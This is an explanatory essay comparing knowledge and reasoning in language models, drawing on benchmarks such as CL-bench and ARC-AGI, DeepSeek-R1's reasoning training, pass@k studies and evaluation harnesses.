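Experiments with retrieval leave open whether a failure comes from the search or from how the model uses the results. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, a test that involves no search. It has 1,899 tasks across 500 contexts, and each context contains all the new knowledge its tasks need.

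Specialists wrote the contexts so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. Some contexts are fictional, such as the laws and past court cases of an invented country. Others alter real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, or use very recent or obscure documents. Each context and its tasks took experts about 20 hours on average. About half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier tasks in the same context.

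The ten leading models the team tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. When the researchers removed the context from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them, so pretraining alone can hardly explain its success with the context.

GPT-5.1's results varied with what the context contained:

| Content of the context | Tasks | Average input in tokens | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
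|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| A system of rules | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| A procedure to carry out | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Data or a simulated environment | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% |

The ten models solved an average of only 11.8% of the tasks in the last row, which require a model to infer laws from data or to work inside an unfamiliar simulation. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a rule than to apply one they have been given. However, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall rate, but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. Most models scored below 11% on the simulations. The tasks in this row also have the longest inputs, so the difficulty of discovering rules may not fully explain the low average.

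The legal tasks show more clearly how much performance depends on what a model has to do with its knowledge. In some, the model is given regulations and must find and apply the right provision. Every model solved more than 29% of these, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In others, the model must give advice on a dispute by identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and applying legal principles. Models did much worse on these, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 percentage points lower.

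In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given a manual for programming delivery drones and used it to spot an invented command, but did not put together a complete procedure from it. The user wanted to send hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind, and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. The model correctly refused because the manual contains no such command. It then had to write a safe alternative, but it left out the documented function for requesting airspace, which the law in this scenario requires. It also never entered the drone's number or the destination.

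Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 61.5% misused part of the context, 55.3% ignored a relevant part of it, and 35.3% broke a formatting rule. The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several faults.

### How strict is the scoring?

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. This rule produces low scores even when answers are fairly good. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, it would solve about 17% of its tasks (0.9¹⁷).

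GPT-5.1 usually came closer to solving the tasks than its score suggests. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with a lower reasoning setting, and it met 76% of the individual criteria but solved 22.55% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one criterion. If those tasks had counted as solved, the model would have solved about 37%, still a minority.

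Zhong and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what they check. Only 22.6% clearly concern the content of the answer. Another 55.4% concern what the researchers call local specifications, which are rules in the context about how to produce a valid answer, and the remaining 22% were ambiguous. In one of their examples, a model has to find irregularities, such as a missing number, in a stream of numbered events. The context specifies the exact warning that the log must contain when a number is missing, so a model that notices the gap but omits the warning fails the task.

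Some of the criteria only test whether the model obeys rules about form, but the largest group of local specifications concerns checks and unusual cases. If the hospital's assistant chose the right antibiotic but skipped a kidney test that the guide requires on another page, a doctor would not call that a mistake of form. The team traced 95.5% of the requirements to the task or its context, but the user's question gives no hint of 76.7% of the requirements, so the model has to recognize for itself which scattered statements matter. Cyc had a similar problem with relevance. Methods that search the context for passages related to the question do little to solve the problem. The team tried twelve existing methods, several of them based on retrieval, and none beat the plain model by more than one point.

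Changing the procedure helped more. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the requirements it found in the context, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair it. With the context unchanged, this raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. The model did worse with lists from other tasks than with no list, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

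The lists covered 94.4% of the relevant criteria, although the model never saw those criteria. Yet it failed almost 72% of the tasks even when given such a list. Finding the requirements was therefore only part of the problem, because the model also had to satisfy all of them in one answer.

Nobody has measured how well people would do. Dou and colleagues decided against a human comparison because the experts who wrote the material already knew it, while other people might lack the background to follow it. A careful professional would presumably miss some criteria too, especially on a first attempt. The results therefore cannot show that models are worse than people at learning from documents.

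### Does length alone do harm?

Input length is an obvious possible cause of these failures. On CL-bench, every model the team examined solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. But a longer manual usually contains more rules and exceptions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

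Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of input length from that of failed retrieval in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They kept the problem the same and padded the input with irrelevant material. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, depending on the model and task, even when the models could find and repeat all the relevant evidence. It also fell when the padding was blank space. It fell even when the researchers blocked attention to the padding, so that the model could use only the relevant words and the main remaining difference was their position in a long input. This is good evidence that length by itself can hurt performance, at least in the models they tested.

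Longer contexts do not always lower scores, however. *CL-bench Life* (April 2026), a companion test, uses group chats, personal notes and activity records. When models could reason before answering, their scores did not fall consistently with length. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, at 23.1%, on contexts longer than 32,000 tokens. The hardest material was self-tracking data such as workout logs, where no model solved more than 10.4% of the tasks. In one such task, a model has to decide which muscles have recovered from an injury and which have stopped improving. No single entry contains the answer, so the model has to compare exercise records from before and after the injury.

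### How later models score

Newer models have not yet clearly improved on these results, although published comparisons lag behind the models. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks in CL-bench, fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke rules that the context stated outright. *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) still cites the 28.1% that GPT-5.1 reached with Zhong and colleagues' procedure as the best reported result. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so that result is weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

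*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) later reported that GPT-5.4 solved 3.73% of CL-bench, a much lower score that is not comparable with the results of Dou and colleagues. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers, whereas the later experiment used GPT-5.4. Gemini Pro scored 6.56% with GPT-5.4 as judge. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's low score to formatting errors and possibly a stricter judge, and draws no strong conclusion from it. When an answer must meet every criterion, a slightly stricter judge can lower the score a great deal.

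*CL-bench Life* better shows how well the models of early 2026 perform, though its tasks are different. It has 405 tasks and the same strict rule. The ten models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% with the context and 1.7% without it. If meeting 60% of the criteria were enough, its score would be about 77%, so most of its answers were at least partly right. Overlooking information also accounted for a smaller share of its failures than of GPT-5.1's on the earlier test. In about 80% of the failed answers, the model misused something in the context, and in 36% it ignored something relevant. In group chats, for example, models often confused who was in charge of what.

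More reasoning improved the results, but only up to a point. GPT-5.4 scored roughly 15% at its low reasoning setting and about 22% at its highest. On a sample of 50 tasks, five models gained little from repeated attempts after the eighth, so most of the remaining failures were probably not due to chance.

On both tests, models needed the supplied knowledge for nearly all the tasks they solved, but it was not enough for most of the tasks they attempted. The knowledge was clearly necessary, because scores fell almost to zero without it. The finding that it was insufficient depends on counting only fully correct answers and on testing models that newer ones have since surpassed. If a later model scored much higher, that would show that the supplied knowledge can be enough for a more capable model. But every model receives the same contexts, so the improvement would have to come from the model's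 own reasoning, training or prior knowledge.

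## Do knowledge and reasoning improve separately?

If knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, developers should be able to improve one without changing the other much. If reasoning is mostly a matter of having enough knowledge, the two should improve together. Nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment on the largest models, but several releases since 2025 come close because their developers put most of their effort into either knowledge or reasoning.

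### GPT-4.5 and o3-mini

In February 2025 OpenAI offered two new models that it had improved in different ways. GPT-4.5, its largest chat model until then, came mainly from more pretraining. The smaller o3-mini had reasoning training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence" and compares both models with the older GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
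|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Multilingual MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

AIME, an American contest for strong high school students, requires ingenuity but little mathematics beyond the school syllabus. o3-mini answered fewer than a quarter as many factual questions correctly as GPT-4.5, but scored more than twice as high on AIME. The gap was much smaller on GPQA, which requires both scientific knowledge and the ability to work with it.

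The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about training. A smaller network can store fewer facts, so o3-mini's poor recall may be due to its size rather than its reasoning training. The models also did different amounts of work, because OpenAI ran o3-mini at its high setting, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, while GPT-4.5 answered without one. The scores also don't fit the idea of reasoning as a single quantity. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, o3-mini led by 61.0% to 38.0%, but on the freelance programming jobs of SWE-Lancer Diamond it trailed by 10.8% to 32.6%.

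GPT-4.5's improvement in mathematics is a larger problem for the idea that knowledge and reasoning improve independently. It nearly quadrupled GPT-4o's score on AIME without the kind of reasoning training o3-mini received. OpenAI credits this to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", its term for the pretraining approach, but the same announcement mentions changes to the architecture and new training techniques that used data from smaller models, so more text was not the only difference. Still, a developer using only pretraining would have seen mathematics improve along with factual recall, though much less than it improved with reasoning training.

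Developers have since combined both kinds of training in their leading models, so such a lopsided pair is hard to find among 2026 models. The closest comparison is between reasoning settings of GPT-5.4, which scored about seven points higher on CL-bench Life at its highest setting than at its low one. The weights and supplied documents were the same, so the gain came from more reasoning over the same knowledge.

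### Reasoning training without new facts

A better test adds reasoning training to a model and changes nothing else. DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. The model had 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. DeepSeek then gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a program could check, and rewarded it for correct final answers. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero because this training included no worked solutions.

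For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each one a reward r, and the training method compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the word choices in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every answer is average and the model learns nothing from the question.

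R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being told to. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since accuracy jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, when the team doubled the maximum length.

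This training could have added very few facts. With 32 questions per step, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Each received one mark for correctness and one for format, roughly two bits, so the marks total about 1.3 megabytes. The questions also contained some information, but training adjusted how the model answered them and did not teach it to reproduce them. Nearly all the facts R1-Zero could use must have come from pretraining.

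The result is therefore good evidence that a model can have the knowledge a problem requires and still fail because it doesn't use that knowledge well enough. But the base model had learned more than facts, since its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning. The researchers also noticed that some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions and a reliable way of checking answers can unlock it.

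The improvement was also uneven. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero met all the requirements in only 46.6% of prompts, and it solved 12.2% of the tasks on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test. The finished R1 model, which had further training on ordinary conversation and software, scored 83.3% and 53.3%. Reasoning training needs a reliable way to check answers, which the researchers say is hard to build for tasks like writing. Changing the training method, like adding data, can thus produce skill mainly in the areas that the reward or the data cover.

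R1's development also casts doubt on tests meant to measure knowledge alone, because a low score can mean that a model lacks the facts or that it fails to recall them. An early version, fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational solutions, scored 59.0% on AIME and 17.8% on SimpleQA. After a round of reasoning training that was not intended to teach facts, the next version scored 74.0% and 28.2%. R1-Zero, built on the same base model, had scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, so the likely explanation is that most of these facts were in the weights throughout and the early fine-tuning had made them harder to recall.

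### Does reasoning training add ability?

A coach can improve a tennis player's results by teaching her a new stroke, or by getting her to use her best existing stroke more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reasoning training has mostly done the equivalent of getting her to use the stroke she has. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

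pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and reasoning training changes the chances as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reasoning training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but it no longer solves B, which the base model occasionally does.

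Yue and colleagues found this pattern on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. The base model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained model could solve.

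Repeated attempts can succeed by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The team therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, which is a stronger check because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The team also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions were typical of what the base model already wrote, but this analysis covered only two problems.

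Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to have an ability. Few teachers would say that a student knows how to solve a problem if she gets it right once in a hundred tries and cannot tell which try was right. By that standard, R1-Zero gained a great deal. Yue and colleagues deliberately use a looser standard because they want to know which solutions a model can produce at all. They acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, so they limit the number of attempts to what someone could realistically run.

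Their evidence is also narrower than the title suggests. Most of the models tested came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the largest had 32 billion weights, and R1-Zero was not included. The team left open whether much more reasoning training would eventually make a model surpass its base model. It also found that six common training methods were far from exhausting what the base models could do, because with each method the trained model's score on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256 attempts.

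Distillation, in which developers train a small model on text written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems that a model could solve. DeepSeek had R1 write out long solutions and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on them. The trained model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, and Yue and colleagues conclude that it had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1. Distillation uses ordinary training on text, so it counts as adding knowledge without changing the method. The useful knowledge was a large collection of worked solutions rather than facts about the world.

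### A controlled test with arithmetic problems

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute with commercial models because they do not know what the pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves. (This Yue is Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University, who was not part of the other team.) They trained networks with 100 million weights on word problems about subjects such as the animals in a zoo, and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

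Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied reasoning training, using problems from a different range of difficulty in each run. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the model became more reliable on its first attempt but solved no more problems in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations raised the 128-attempt score by as much as 42%, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which this training had not included.

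Training worked best at what the researchers call the edge of competence, where the base model usually fails but occasionally succeeds. Under the formula for the advantage, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it makes six attempts and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, this happens 99.4% of the time. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one succeeds 47% of the time, and training can reinforce it.

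On this account, the two sides studied different tasks. Pretraining text is full of ordinary mathematics and programming, so reasoning training can add little there beyond reliability. Researchers who reported new abilities had mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covered. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on small networks doing arithmetic. It also leaves R1-Zero's case unresolved, because a single-attempt score of 15.6% doesn't show how many AIME problems its base model could have solved in hundreds of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly answers Yue and colleagues' question in its title, claiming that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

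A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge a network needs before reasoning training can work. During pretraining, the network trained on problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, in another setting, such as a school. The team varied the share of pretraining data that came from the second setting. Reasoning training then used problems of every length from both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the network never learned to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1%, it could solve even those with 20 operations.

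This result fits the claim that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Reasoning training didn't help when the network lacked the basic vocabulary and relations of a setting. Once it had them, it learned to combine them into solutions ten times as long as any in its pretraining data for that setting. On the harder problems, these solutions often differed in structure from those it had learned in the familiar setting, so it was not simply copying them with new nouns. However, the 1% of pretraining data about schools was still a large amount, around 100 million tokens. The operations were also always familiar, so the experiment shows a network combining known steps into longer solutions but not finding a new kind of step.

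The researchers also tried mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reasoning training. It works like pretraining but uses a narrower selection of text, in this case problems with 11 to 14 operations. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reasoning training beat reasoning training alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Well-chosen data therefore made reasoning training more effective.

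### Ten abilities scored separately

Psychologists' tests offer another way of comparing knowledge with reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, up to 10 points for each of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
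| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, meaning the ability to solve problems that learned habits do not cover. This would be very strange in a person, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. Two years later, the reasoning score had risen by seven points and the knowledge score by one. This looks like strong evidence that the two improve separately.

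However, part of the contrast comes from the scale, because general knowledge had only two points left to gain. The test also covers only what a well-educated adult would know, so GPT-5 could have learned much more about medieval law or protein chemistry without its score changing. OpenAI also changed far more than the reasoning training between the two models. Ten of the 30 points gained came from seeing and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 in this comparison could not do.

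The reasoning score combines several abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, but only half marks for induction, which means discovering the rule behind a set of examples. It got no marks for adaptation. The adaptation test involves sorting cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each choice was right, and noticing when the rule changes. Adaptation is the part closest to what Chollet means by intelligence, but it was worth only one point in a hundred.

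All ten abilities count equally toward the total. GPT-5 would have scored 97% if the total had included only knowledge, language and mathematics, and 38% if it had included only reasoning and the three kinds of memory. Adding the scores also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying them instead, on the grounds that a mind is only as useful as its weakest part, would give both models a total of zero, because neither could store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among many, warn that the total could be misleading, and recommend reporting all ten scores. The 57% total is also for a 2025 model.

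They also warn that developers can use a strong ability to hide a missing one. A long context can substitute for lasting memory, and a search tool for reliable recall. The hospital's assistant might appear to remember last week's patients because a program pastes their records into its context every morning, but it would have learned nothing from treating them. That would require continual learning rather than a larger store of documents.

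Schooling provides a rough human comparison, since it supplies knowledge over many years and psychologists have studied whether it also raises general ability. It does raise test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates of the effect, some from reforms that kept children in school longer. An extra year added between one and five IQ points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. But higher scores could reflect a general improvement or several specific ones. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at about age 11, and gave them ten tests at about 70. The data fitted best if schooling had acted directly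 on seven of the tests and not on g, the statistical factor that summarizes what all the scores have in common. The seven included puzzles with abstract patterns, so the specific skills went beyond remembered facts. Participants were not randomly assigned to longer or shorter schooling, and the interpretation depends on what g is. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a summary of the correlations among abilities. If it is only a summary, schooling could improve many abilities without working through a single general one.

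### Could a model reason better if it knew less?

Lenat thought a machine needed a vast store of facts before it could think well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested nearly the opposite in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks language models rely too much on memorized material, which makes them weak on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of the stored knowledge and keep what he calls a cognitive core, the part used to approach problems. The core would look up facts as needed, and he guessed that it might eventually fit into about a billion weights. He thinks people benefit from their poor memories because they have to look for patterns when they can't memorize everything.

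Some of the evidence supports him. In the regression experiments, the smaller network needed fewer training tasks to move beyond recall, and o3-mini did very well at contest mathematics despite poor factual recall. But o3-mini still had a good deal of knowledge, since it matched GPT-4o on multilingual MMLU. It also shows a danger in knowing less, because it answered 80.3% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly when it could have declined to answer. A core that looked up its facts would first have to recognize that it did not know them, and then work out which facts to look for, which itself takes some knowledge of the subject.

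The 1% result also suggests that such a core would need some minimum of knowledge, because reasoning training failed in a setting about which the network knew almost nothing. Karpathy expects the core to keep some basic knowledge. Even a core that contains little knowledge could take a lot of compute to produce. The small Qwen model learned to solve problems beyond its base model's ability by training on the output of R1, which had nearly a hundred times as many weights and had been trained on trillions of words. A compact reasoner may be easier to distill from a large model trained on a lot of text than to train from scratch.

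## How do current systems handle problems that stored knowledge does not cover?

Karpathy's cognitive core would have to solve problems whose answers it had not stored. Chollet's puzzles, first published in 2019 and now known as ARC-AGI, test this ability. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. The best models now solve nearly everything in all three, so the debate is now about how they became able to.

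### What the puzzles control for

In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees pairs of four-by-four grids. One grid in each pair has blank cells, and the other shows the same grid filled in. No text explains the rule, but most people soon notice that every row and column of a finished grid contains each of four colors once. The solver then has to fill in a new grid. For example, a row with red, yellow, green and a blank needs blue.

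Other puzzles use larger grids and different rules. They typically come with three solved examples, and the solver gets two attempts at each new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzles as requiring only core knowledge, with no language or specialist facts, so missing facts are unlikely to explain a failure. The answers are also hard to look up, because ARC Prize does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores. Prior knowledge can still help, since anyone who has done a sudoku has a head start on the four-color puzzle. Some of the "semi-private" puzzles may also have leaked, because ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test their models.

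ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player can see the grid and choose actions, but has to find out what the actions do, what happens when the player meets a guard, how the patrols travel, and how to win. Unlike an ARC-AGI-1 solver, which has all the evidence from the start, the player must choose actions that produce it.

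A program might win such a game by trying everything, so the score also depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In terms of Chollet's formula, this scoring penalizes a system for needing a lot of experience. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

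### From near zero to near-perfect scores

Larger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. In ARC Prize's table from mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, two large models that answered without long reasoning, scored only 5.5% and 4.4%. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model with reasoning training, scored 16.5% at its low setting for about the same cost.

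The breakthrough on the ARC-AGI puzzles came in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, enough to write 1,024 solutions per puzzle instead of six. ARC Prize argued that adapting to something new requires both stored procedures and the ability to combine them into a new one. It said earlier language models had "more than enough" stored procedures but could only retrieve and apply them one at a time. ARC Prize thought that o3 searched through many written-out chains of steps for one that fitted the puzzle, but said it was guessing at the details.

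On this account, a large increase in stored knowledge added five points, while a change in method added about seventy. This difference is some of the best evidence that knowledge alone was not enough. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the 400 public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. GPT-4o may have read the same puzzles online without gaining much from them, but reading puzzles is different from training to solve them.

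ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle, but the released version of o3, which differed from the preview, scored only 6.5% at its high setting. By December 2025, ARC Prize had reported a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were even lower. No leading model reached 1% in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two later models 0.43% and 0.18%. The scores then rose much faster than they had on the older versions:

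| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | o3 (high) | – | 6.5% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

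GPT-6.2 is one of several top scorers on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both from November. But a model that can infer a rule from complete examples evidently can't always find one by exploring, since some models on the same list do well on the older puzzles and still fail at the games. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model from October scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

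### Two scores for one model

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the program that sends a model each new screen, carries out the model's action, and controls how much of the past the model can see on its next turn. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and it carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and summarizes the record of a long game, which OpenAI calls compaction. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

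OpenAI had already investigated a similar gap in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The two settings let the model keep what it had worked out during play, without adding any information about the games.

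Astra gained from the Provider Adapter even with OpenAI's reasoning effort setting at "none", scoring 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best Standard score. Oddly, in the Standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps a model that does a little private reasoning loses it each turn, while one that does none has to put everything useful into its notes.

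Chollet considers harnesses that contain knowledge of the test unfair but, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can turn on and that nobody designed for this test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that engineers had written by hand. It scored 97.1% on a game the engineers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the skill had come from the engineers.

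Astra's 99.9% counts under Chollet's rule. It is also the better estimate of whether Astra can learn a new game, since people keep their thoughts from one move to the next when they are tested. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and it also measures the ability to decide what is worth writing down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should have too. The most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, is one to avoid because those scores come from different harnesses.

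With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in games they could win. Astra also used its own shorthand in its notes. For example, "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two colored mechanisms in a fixed order. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze in tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. That trial is not a fair comparison with people, who had no such tools, but it shows Astra building and correcting a model of a game.

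### How little knowledge can a system start with?

Language models store an enormous amount of knowledge, but it is unclear whether this helps them with puzzles that require very little. Several small systems can solve such puzzles without it.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and learns only from ARC-style grid puzzles, with no pretraining on text. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It revises the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, with almost 100,000 times as many weights, scored 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2, though not necessarily on the same puzzles.

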